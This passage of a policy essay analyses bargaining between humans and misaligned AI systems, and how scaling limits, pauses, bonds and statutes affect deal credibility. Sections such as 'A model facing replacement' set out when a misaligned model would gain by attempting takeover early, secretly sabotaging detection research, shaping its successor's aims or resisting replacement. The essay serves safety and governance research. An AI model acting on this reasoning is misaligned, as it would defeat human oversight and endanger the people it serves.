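Knowledge raises a different difficulty, since nobody can hand it back. Chadefaux replies that knowledge and morale mostly add to power by making material resources more effective. He suggests a formula such as

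p = M^a × I^(1 − a),

where M stands for material resources, I for immaterial ones, and a for the relative importance of the material ones. The sides could then offset a gain in knowledge by cutting M. If better training methods tripled I and a were 0.5, cutting computing power to a third would keep p where it was. But if a were 0.25, computing power would have to fall to one twenty-seventh. How fast a compute cap would need to tighten therefore depends on a number that nobody has estimated for AI.

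The remaining exception concerns things that people want for their own sake but also make them stronger, such as land, money or computing power. Fearon found that gradual bargaining over such things stays peaceful. Chadefaux shows that this result depends on both sides valuing the future equally. If the rising side is less patient, it may refuse a small share now in return for a larger one later.

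Suppose that humans start with a 90% chance of winning, a war costs each side 0.02, and the winner holds the whole stake for two periods. Humans value both periods equally and make the offers. In the second period, their chance of winning is the fourth power of the share they kept in the first, so a small concession weakens them a lot. To stay at peace, they have to keep at least 0.949 of the stake in the first period. A patient AI side could let them keep up to about 0.957, because it would gain later. An AI side that cared only about the first period would fight rather than let them keep more than 0.92, and no deal would be possible. (The numbers are invented.)

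An AI system that expects its developer to replace it before the second period has little reason to be patient, even if AI systems as a group are getting stronger. Humans could then be a patient, declining side facing an impatient, rising one, which is the combination Chadefaux considers most dangerous.

### A promise about the developer's own business

In Chadefaux's model, the rising side makes the concession, and the concession is complete once that side scraps its ships. With a scaling limit, the developer decides how powerful AI systems become, although it may be on the side that their growth weakens, and it earns money from that growth. It also usually promises only to refrain from some future training, so it keeps the chips and staff it would need to break the promise a month later. The limits on chip production in the MIRI draft treaty are closer to scrapping ships.

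An AI system has a reason to care whether the developer's promise to keep the limit is credible. If it thinks the developer will drop the limit, it should also expect humans to act before the next jump in power rather than keep a deal.

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It is about governments, but most of the methods it considers have some equivalent for an AI company.

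The most familiar method is tying hands, which means arranging to be penalized for breaking a promise. A published scaling policy does this to some extent, because employees, customers or lawmakers may punish a company that ignores it. But the penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise, and that gain grows as AI becomes more powerful. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause and remained a leading developer, so the penalty was evidently bearable.

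A company could instead try to show that it is serious by taking on a cost now that it can't recover, whatever it does later. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that these sunk costs are unlikely to work, because a state that secretly plans to exploit its advantage gains even more from looking harmless and so will accept the same cost. Ongoing expenses that a state pays whatever it does, which the paper calls installment costs, have the same weakness. By this reasoning, a developer's permanent safety team would not prove its restraint.

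An observer may learn more about a company from its willingness to lose time than from its willingness to lose money. A six-week delay is worse for a company determined to stay in the lead than for one content with second place, so accepting the delay is some evidence of how much a company wants to win. But a short delay reveals little, and it doesn't affect what the company will want to do next year.

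*Demonstrating Restraint* finds more promise in what it calls reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that a state recovers by keeping its word. A developer could deposit a bond with an independent body. If it would gain G by breaking the limit and inspectors would catch it with probability q, the bond B deters it only if

qB > G.

If a company could gain $5 billion by cheating and had a 50% chance of being caught, the bond would have to be more than $10 billion to deter it. A fixed sum might also seem small if AI made the economy much richer. Posting the bond in the company's own shares would help, since their value would probably rise along with the gain from cheating.

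The strongest method is to make the forbidden action impossible, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls a foreclosure guarantee. Hardware could block certain systems from running, though the paper cites an estimate that the most flexible version might take several years to develop. Each model might also refuse to help build a successor unless the successor carried the same restriction. Nobody knows how to make a restriction last through many generations of models. If somebody found a way, developers might be unable to correct a badly chosen restriction.

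Another problem is that the people in charge can be replaced, or their aims can change once great power is within reach. A bond or a hardware lock would probably survive a change of chief executive better than a reputation.

### Company policies, the White House accord and statutes

A company can revise its own scaling policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. A promise shared by several companies might be harder to drop. In September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

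Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or method for testing models.

None of the agreed measures limits how capable a model may become or how quickly, and this is the larger gap for a deal with an AI system. A company could follow all the measures while p rose as fast as its chips allowed. The outside audits could still be useful because they would produce evidence that the company had not written itself, even if it chose the auditor.

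The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. A statute limiting growth would be more credible than a company's promise, mainly because the company could not repeal it. The condition for the bond also applies to fines, so if the penalty were small or inspection weak, a profitable breach would still be worthwhile. But a statute can bind domestic rivals, which eases the third-party problem, and it can put enforcement in the hands of people who don't share in the developer's profits.

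That last advantage depends on what the government wants. Voters stand to lose power to AI systems while receiving only part of the profits, so their representatives have some reason to enforce a limit, but a government that wants powerful AI for its military has a reason to make exceptions. An AI system could not normally go to court over a breach, since the law doesn't treat it as a person. It would have to rely on humans to enforce the limit for their own benefit.

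### A model facing replacement

AI systems may gain power as a group while each model loses it. Redwood Research illustrates this with a story set in 2028. A misaligned model automates software engineering but is too weak to take over its company. Nine months later, its developer deploys a misaligned successor that can automate all AI research, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. The first model never tries to take over, and humans never learn that it was misaligned.

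Under Redwood Research's definition, a model is "early" only if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either itself or through a successor that pursues its aims. If a successor has a 20% chance of taking over and a 5% chance of sharing the first model's aims, the first model has a 1% chance of gaining control this way. If the chance of shared aims is 50%, the first model's chance rises to 10%, and it no longer counts as early, although its own abilities are the same.

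Redwood Research expects that two misaligned models would often have different aims, especially if a model cares mainly about itself. A model could try to shape its successor's aims during training, but it would have to do so secretly, and its developer would already have failed to shape the model's own aims despite having far more freedom. Developers could make shared aims even less likely by changing the training data between generations.

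A pause delays the model's replacement and gives humans time to get better at detecting misalignment. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of taking over if it acts now, and better detection would cut this to 0.1%. A successor would have a 20% chance, or 1% with better detection. The table shows what the model can expect if it waits.

| What the model expects of its successors | No pause | Pause without better detection | Pause with better detection |
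|---|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance that they share its aims | 10% | 10%, but later | 0.5% |
| No chance that they share its aims | 0% | 1% until the restart | 0.1% |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out any payment for cooperating. They give different answers in each of the four cases with a pause:

- **Shared aims, no better detection.** The model already had a good reason to wait, and a temporary pause barely changes that. A permanent ceiling would be different, because the stronger successor would never arrive.
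- **Shared aims, better detection.** The pause creates a reason to act early. Waiting was worth ten times as much as acting, and it is now worth half as much.
- **Different aims, no better detection.** The pause removes the reason to act early, since the model can act just as well next month. The reason returns shortly before the restart.
- **Different aims, better detection.** The model still has a reason to act early, but with a new deadline. If its developer would have replaced it in six months and the new detection methods will be ready in three, the pause makes its position more urgent.

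The most dangerous moment could therefore be the start of a pause that humans intend to use well. A model could act early by attacking openly or by quietly sabotaging the detection research. Sabotage is less likely to be discovered, and Redwood Research already expects it from such models.

An offer of payment changes this comparison. Without a pause, a model that expects its successors to share its aims would want a payment worth at least 10% of what it would gain by taking over. Once it expects better detection, its best alternative is to act now, so it would accept anything worth more than 1%. The pause therefore makes the payment needed much smaller, provided that the offer reaches the model before it acts. A developer would do well to make the offer when it announces the research, or earlier. Waiting would also leave the model with less to offer, since a confession is worth less once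 humans can detect misalignment themselves.

A pause also directly benefits a model that doesn't expect its successors to share its aims, because a more powerful system with different aims threatens the model as well as humans. A developer could then offer to replace the model more slowly as part of a deal with it. The same offer would set back a model that hopes its successors will carry on its aims.

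Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned model's prospects improve drastically once it can fully automate AI research. Such a model would probably also be good at planning a takeover, and automated research would give AI systems more power while humans lost oversight of the research. If the guess is right, a limit just below that level would prolong the period in which payments can stay small. The group offers no measurements to support the guess, and a model with an unusually good chance of shaping its successor could leave that period well before it can fully automate AI research.

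### The dispute over self-improvement

Goldstein expects an AI's right to improve itself to become a central point of dispute, and writes that "no obvious compromise is possible" because even a limited right would shift some power to the AI.

Chadefaux's result suggests that the two sides could get around this by combining a concession that strengthens the AI with one that weakens it. If a were 0.5 in the formula above, an AI system whose skill rose by 25% would have to give up 20% of its computing power to keep p the same. If a were 0.25, it would have to give up almost half. Even without an offset, a small power shift need not end a deal, because humans can tolerate any total rise below the limit derived earlier.

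Goldstein's own explanation of why AI systems would want to improve themselves also leaves room for a compromise. He expects them to want greater capability because it would help them achieve almost any goal. Capability would then be only a means, like the resources in Chadefaux's model, so humans could offer to further an AI system's goal directly. An AI system that valued becoming more capable for its own sake would be much harder to satisfy.

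These answers work only if the sides can measure an improvement and it stops where they agreed. Recursive self-improvement may meet neither condition. If each gain speeds up the next, permission for a small improvement could lead to a large one before anyone measures it, and cutting the system's computing power afterwards might be too late. The system could also use what it had learned to design another system outside the agreement. Goldstein seems right about AI systems that improve themselves without supervision, but too pessimistic about improvements that humans carry out and test one at a time.

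### Evidence that an AI system could check

To rely on a limit, an AI system would need evidence that the limit exists and that the developer is keeping to it. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a similar problem between states, where a rival has to verify that known AI systems obey the restriction and that no secret ones exist. A model that works on AI research inside a company might be able to do part of the first check, since it may see the code and results of training runs, but it would have little chance of ruling out secret runs.

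The model's greater difficulty is that its developer controls most of what it reads. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, researchers often place models in simulations without telling them, and developers have a particular incentive to trick models into revealing misalignment. A message announcing a pause could easily be part of such a test.

Evidence that a limit is real is stronger when it would be harder to fake. Suppose a model initially assigns a 50% chance that a limit is real. If a developer with a real limit would always announce it, and a developer without one would make the same announcement 80% of the time, the announcement raises the model's estimate only to about 56%. Evidence that would always appear with a real limit, but only 5% of the time without one, raises the estimate to about 95%.

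By this standard, a statute is better evidence than a company's statement, because courts, newspapers and rival companies would all leave independent records of it. It also helps if a limit predates a model's training, because the model can then learn about it from many sources in its training data, whereas it would learn about a later limit mainly through prompts or searches that its developer could alter. Redwood Research similarly argues that the foundation that would hold payments for AI systems should be set up soon, so that future models learn about it in training.

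A record of kept promises would also help. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, in some cases offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that the model accepted the deal over 75% of the time and that the researchers did donate $4,000. However, the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections directly to Fish. The experiment is a useful precedent for paying, but weak evidence that payment makes a deal work. It also didn't test whether a model would rely on a promise to limit its successors.

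Lukas Finnveden and two colleagues have proposed that developers adopt honesty policies. Under such a policy, a company would attach a mark to genuine offers and compensate models that it had deceived in safety tests. A developer could use the same mark to tell a model about a pause, when it would end and how work would restart. But many methods of detecting misalignment rely on deceiving models, and a pause meant to improve those methods would probably involve more deception. The mark would remain believable only if the company never used it in deceptive tests.

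## What the limits cost

Limits on AI development delay the good that stronger systems might do along with the harm. A limit is worth using to protect deals only if the conflict it prevents would do more harm than the delay, and if no less harmful measure would protect those deals equally well.

### Benefits the public waits for

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from disease and old age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts such deaths as a cost of waiting, because he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If everyone's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x. Launching now rather than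 never raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below 33%.

Few supporters of limits want to wait forever, so it is more useful to model how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk, as Bostrom does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait in his models is 8.1 months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the best waits for those starting risks are 2.6 and 3.9 years.

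Let P be the risk of catastrophe at launch, r the share of that risk that a year of safety work removes, and m the yearly death rate. Another year of waiting pays roughly as long as

rP > m(1 − P).

The left-hand side is the chance that the extra year prevents a catastrophe. The right-hand side is the chance that a given person dies during the year and misses a launch that would have gone well. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, m = 2.5%. With P = 20% and r = 10%, both sides equal 0.02, which is why the best wait is so short.

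Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, disputes this 2.5% death rate in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, whereas a rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths next year. The higher rate matches the average remaining lifespan only if deaths are spread evenly over time, but most people alive today will die decades from now. Carlsmith's figure seems better for delays of a few years. With m = 0.75% and everything else unchanged, the 8.1-month wait in Bostrom's simplest timing model becomes about 11 years. This is probably an overestimate, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

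Carlsmith also considers the risk that another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation during the wait for safe superintelligence. He puts this risk at about 0.1% a year. He estimates that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks would be easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades. He also criticises advocates of restraint who would wait even at a risk of 1% or less, without asking how fast the risk is falling.

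Bostrom's models count only people alive today. In a comment on his paper on LessWrong, he says he would not endorse this view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible one. Giving weight to future generations favours longer waits, although *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a risk of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's results favour speed when the initial risk is low, but often favour waiting for years when it is 50% or more.

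A limit may also delay less than these models assume. As described in Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*. This scenario could be far too optimistic, but people could clearly receive many benefits from AI before superintelligence arrives.

### Lost leads and weaker research tools

A developer that stops while others continue risks losing its lead. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a developer uses spare time for safety without falling behind, from dropping out of the race. A lead may not last long. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up with a paused leader in just over two years, and a rival with a hundredth does so in about four and a half. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the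 rival with a tenth would need about 15 months.

A limit on one developer could endanger a deal if it shrinks that developer's next step while a rival's grows, perhaps because customers and investors move to the rival. If so, p could rise as fast as before. Carlsmith also worries that democracies might give up their lead to authoritarian states that could use AI to gain lasting dominance.

Coordination would lower this cost, and it may be easier than people assume. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose a country values a surviving future that it leads at 1, one that its rival leads at 0.6, and a shared one at 0.8 (these values are invented). If the rival holds back, holding back too is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and rushing is worth 0.5. If the rival rushes, winning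 the race is worth 0.5 and losing it is worth 0.24. Each country therefore does best by matching the other, so a credible sign of restraint can give the rival a reason to hold back too. This reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe the risk is real.

Restraint might also make a country safer. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that rivals who see American AI development as a severe threat may become more likely to take extreme preventive action.

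Limits can slow safety research too, because researchers must work with weaker models. Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once the first system with general human-level abilities exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore often favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that level of capability and then pausing briefly before deployment.

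Kokotajlo also wants help from expert-level AI. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. A cap below expert level would rule out this help. If Amodei is right that researchers can already learn a great deal from current models, a short delay now would probably set alignment research back less.

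Bostrom's timing has a serious drawback for deals, because by the time the pause begins, the powerful system already exists inside a company and p may have risen by more than humans can tolerate.

### Enforcement and who controls it

The equipment needed to enforce a limit may be fairly cheap. 80,000 Hours summarises Kokotajlo's estimate that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other.

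Watching researchers would be much harder. Carlsmith thinks a government could enforce a ban on some AI research at home fairly well, as governments already do for some work on dangerous pathogens. But it would need surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself" to be confident that nobody in a rival country was secretly improving training methods. He compares this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective verification and did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret programme for years. People would have to live under the surveillance whether or not they worked on AI.

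Enforcement also gives power to whoever administers the limit, which is Carlsmith's main worry. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. Rival states have no neutral body to do this. To judge whether a new American model was safe, international inspectors might need to see how it worked, and the United States would expect some of them to pass the details to China. Countries could avoid the problem by sharing all their designs, but the leader would give up its advantage. They could also merge their projects or let one dominant country impose the rules, but either option would concentrate enormous power.

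Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push AI work from companies into the military, where there is less public oversight. He also warns that a pause meant to be brief could become permanent.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and publish how they train models, to avoid a single global regulator. Kokotajlo argues that racing would also concentrate power, perhaps in one to three companies. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a stronger objection to centralised international schemes than to a domestic limit on pace, though a domestic limit does less about foreign rivals.

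### What AI systems lose

A limit can also deny AI systems computing power, influence or the chance to improve themselves. Estimates of this loss would depend heavily on whether digital minds have moral status, a question Bostrom sets aside. The loss matters in bargaining either way, because it affects which terms AI systems will accept.

In the first worked example, a rise in p from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the AI side's minimum share from 0.08 to 0.24. A limit that held p at 0.1 could therefore leave the AI side with 0.16 less of the stake in every later period. If p had been going to reach 0.4, humans would have fought first, leaving the AI side with 0.08 on average, so the same limit would make it no worse off. An AI system therefore has more reason to resist a limit that humans impose only to get better terms for themselves than one that prevents a fight.

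### When a year's delay pays

These costs can be set against the cost of conflict in a rough calculation. It is an illustration, and none of the authors above proposes it. Suppose a year's delay costs a share c of everything at stake, conflict destroys a share d, and the delay lowers the chance of conflict by Δ. The delay saves Δd on average, so it pays when

Δ > c/d.

If c = 0.05 and d = 0.2, a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the chance of conflict by more than 25 percentage points. If the chance was below 25% to begin with, the delay would not be worth it even if it removed the danger completely.

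This calculation treats losses to humans and AI systems alike, and ignores who wins. If humans care only about their own share and would otherwise keep the whole stake, their average loss from a conflict is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

With p = 0.5, they lose 0.6 on average, so the delay has to lower the chance of conflict by only about 8 percentage points. If they were certain to lose everything, 5 points would be enough. The table shows how much the result depends on the yearly loss from delay.

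| Yearly cost of delay | Basis | Fall in the chance of conflict needed if 20% is lost | Fall needed if everything is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Carlsmith's estimate of other existential risks | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 0.75% | Carlsmith's death rate | 3.75 points | 0.75 points |
| 2.5% | Bostrom's death rate | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 5% | Invented for this example | 25 points | 5 points |

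The last column overstates the case for delay if the alternative is a deal with a strong AI side. At p = 0.5, humans can keep at most 0.6 of the stake in a deal and expect 0.4 from fighting. They therefore lose 0.2 if a deal fails, and with c = 0.05 the requirement returns to 25 points. But a limit that holds p down also lets humans concede less while peace lasts, and the calculation leaves out this benefit.

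Delay looks much worse if it only postpones the shift in power, so that humans face the same chance of conflict a year later. With δ = 0.95, postponing a 50% chance of losing everything is worth 0.025 to humans today, which is half of what they lose from the delay. Even if they were certain to lose everything, they would only break even. A pause that ends in a restart jump could have this result, as could a compute cap that better algorithms gradually undermine.

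Longer delays have to achieve more to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a rise of 0.5 in p led to a fight when spread over five years but not over 11. If the slower schedule puts off the benefits by six years at 5% a year, it loses about 26% of the stake, more than the 20% that fighting would destroy. At 0.75% a year, it loses about 4%, and slowing down is clearly worthwhile if it prevents a fight that would otherwise be certain. Carlsmith's figures leave out improvements in the quality of life, so the true loss may be higher. Even so, they make a good case for a few years of delay if the delay prevents conflict.

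### Other ways to preserve a deal

A deal between patient parties fails when the shift in power D exceeds d/(1 − d), so a developer could try to raise that threshold instead of slowing capability growth.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages would make peace with humans more valuable. People might then give an AI system computing power for its own goals in return for a cancer cure. A right not to be shut down would work less well, because it helps the AI system only by making its owner worse off. For example, it would stop an owner from replacing a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals with one that shares 80%. Humans also could not credibly promise to honour the right as AI systems grew more capable.

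Suppose trade adds g to the stake in every period of peace and stops if the two sides fight. A deal between patient parties then fails only when

D > (d + g)/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2 and g = 0.2, trade doubles the largest tolerable shift from 0.25 to 0.5. In the example with δ = 0.95, p could then rise by 0.5 in a single year without ending the deal. Without trade, the same rise would have to take 11 years. Trade helps proportionally more when shutdown causes little loss. With d = 0.01, the same gains raise the largest tolerable shift from 0.01 to 0.21.

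The main weakness is that humans must still have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein reply that even if AI systems become better at every task, people could keep a comparative advantage, so AI systems would gain by leaving them some work and doing more valuable work instead. But the gains could become small just as p becomes large, particularly if an AI system could cheaply run another copy to do the work. A compute cap might help by keeping AI labour scarce. Property also lets AI systems build up resources that could increase their power, so the rights could increase both D and g.

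Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic about trade with a much stronger AI. In Thompson's model, an AI that cares nothing for human welfare may take less than it could if people can move to a rival AI, or if leaving them enough to keep producing increases what it can take later. If the AI has no lasting stake in human production, people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, so it must compensate them in advance for anything more. The worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave it, and the AI ignores the future. All of this depends on human output being worth more to the AI than the land, energy and materials that people use.

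An outside guarantor could instead make fighting less attractive by threatening to take F from the AI side if it broke the agreed terms and fought. The threshold becomes (d + F)/(1 − d), so a penalty of 0.05 raises it from 0.25 to about 0.31. But the guarantor must be able and willing to act after the AI side has grown stronger. Salib and Goldstein doubt that ordinary courts could enforce a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. A group of powerful states might do better, but they would have their own interests in AI. A guarantor that could punish only the AI side would not make human promises more credible.

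| Change | Largest tolerable shift if d = 0.2 | Largest tolerable shift if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Trade adds 0.2 to the stake | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| A guarantor can impose a penalty of 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Safeguards can keep D small if they improve along with the models, but they don't raise the threshold. Their main weakness is that a more capable model may find a way around them. They also take time to build. Kokotajlo compares them to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive, and expects some safety measures to require longer training runs. A developer that relies on safeguards to avoid a pause may therefore still have to slow down.
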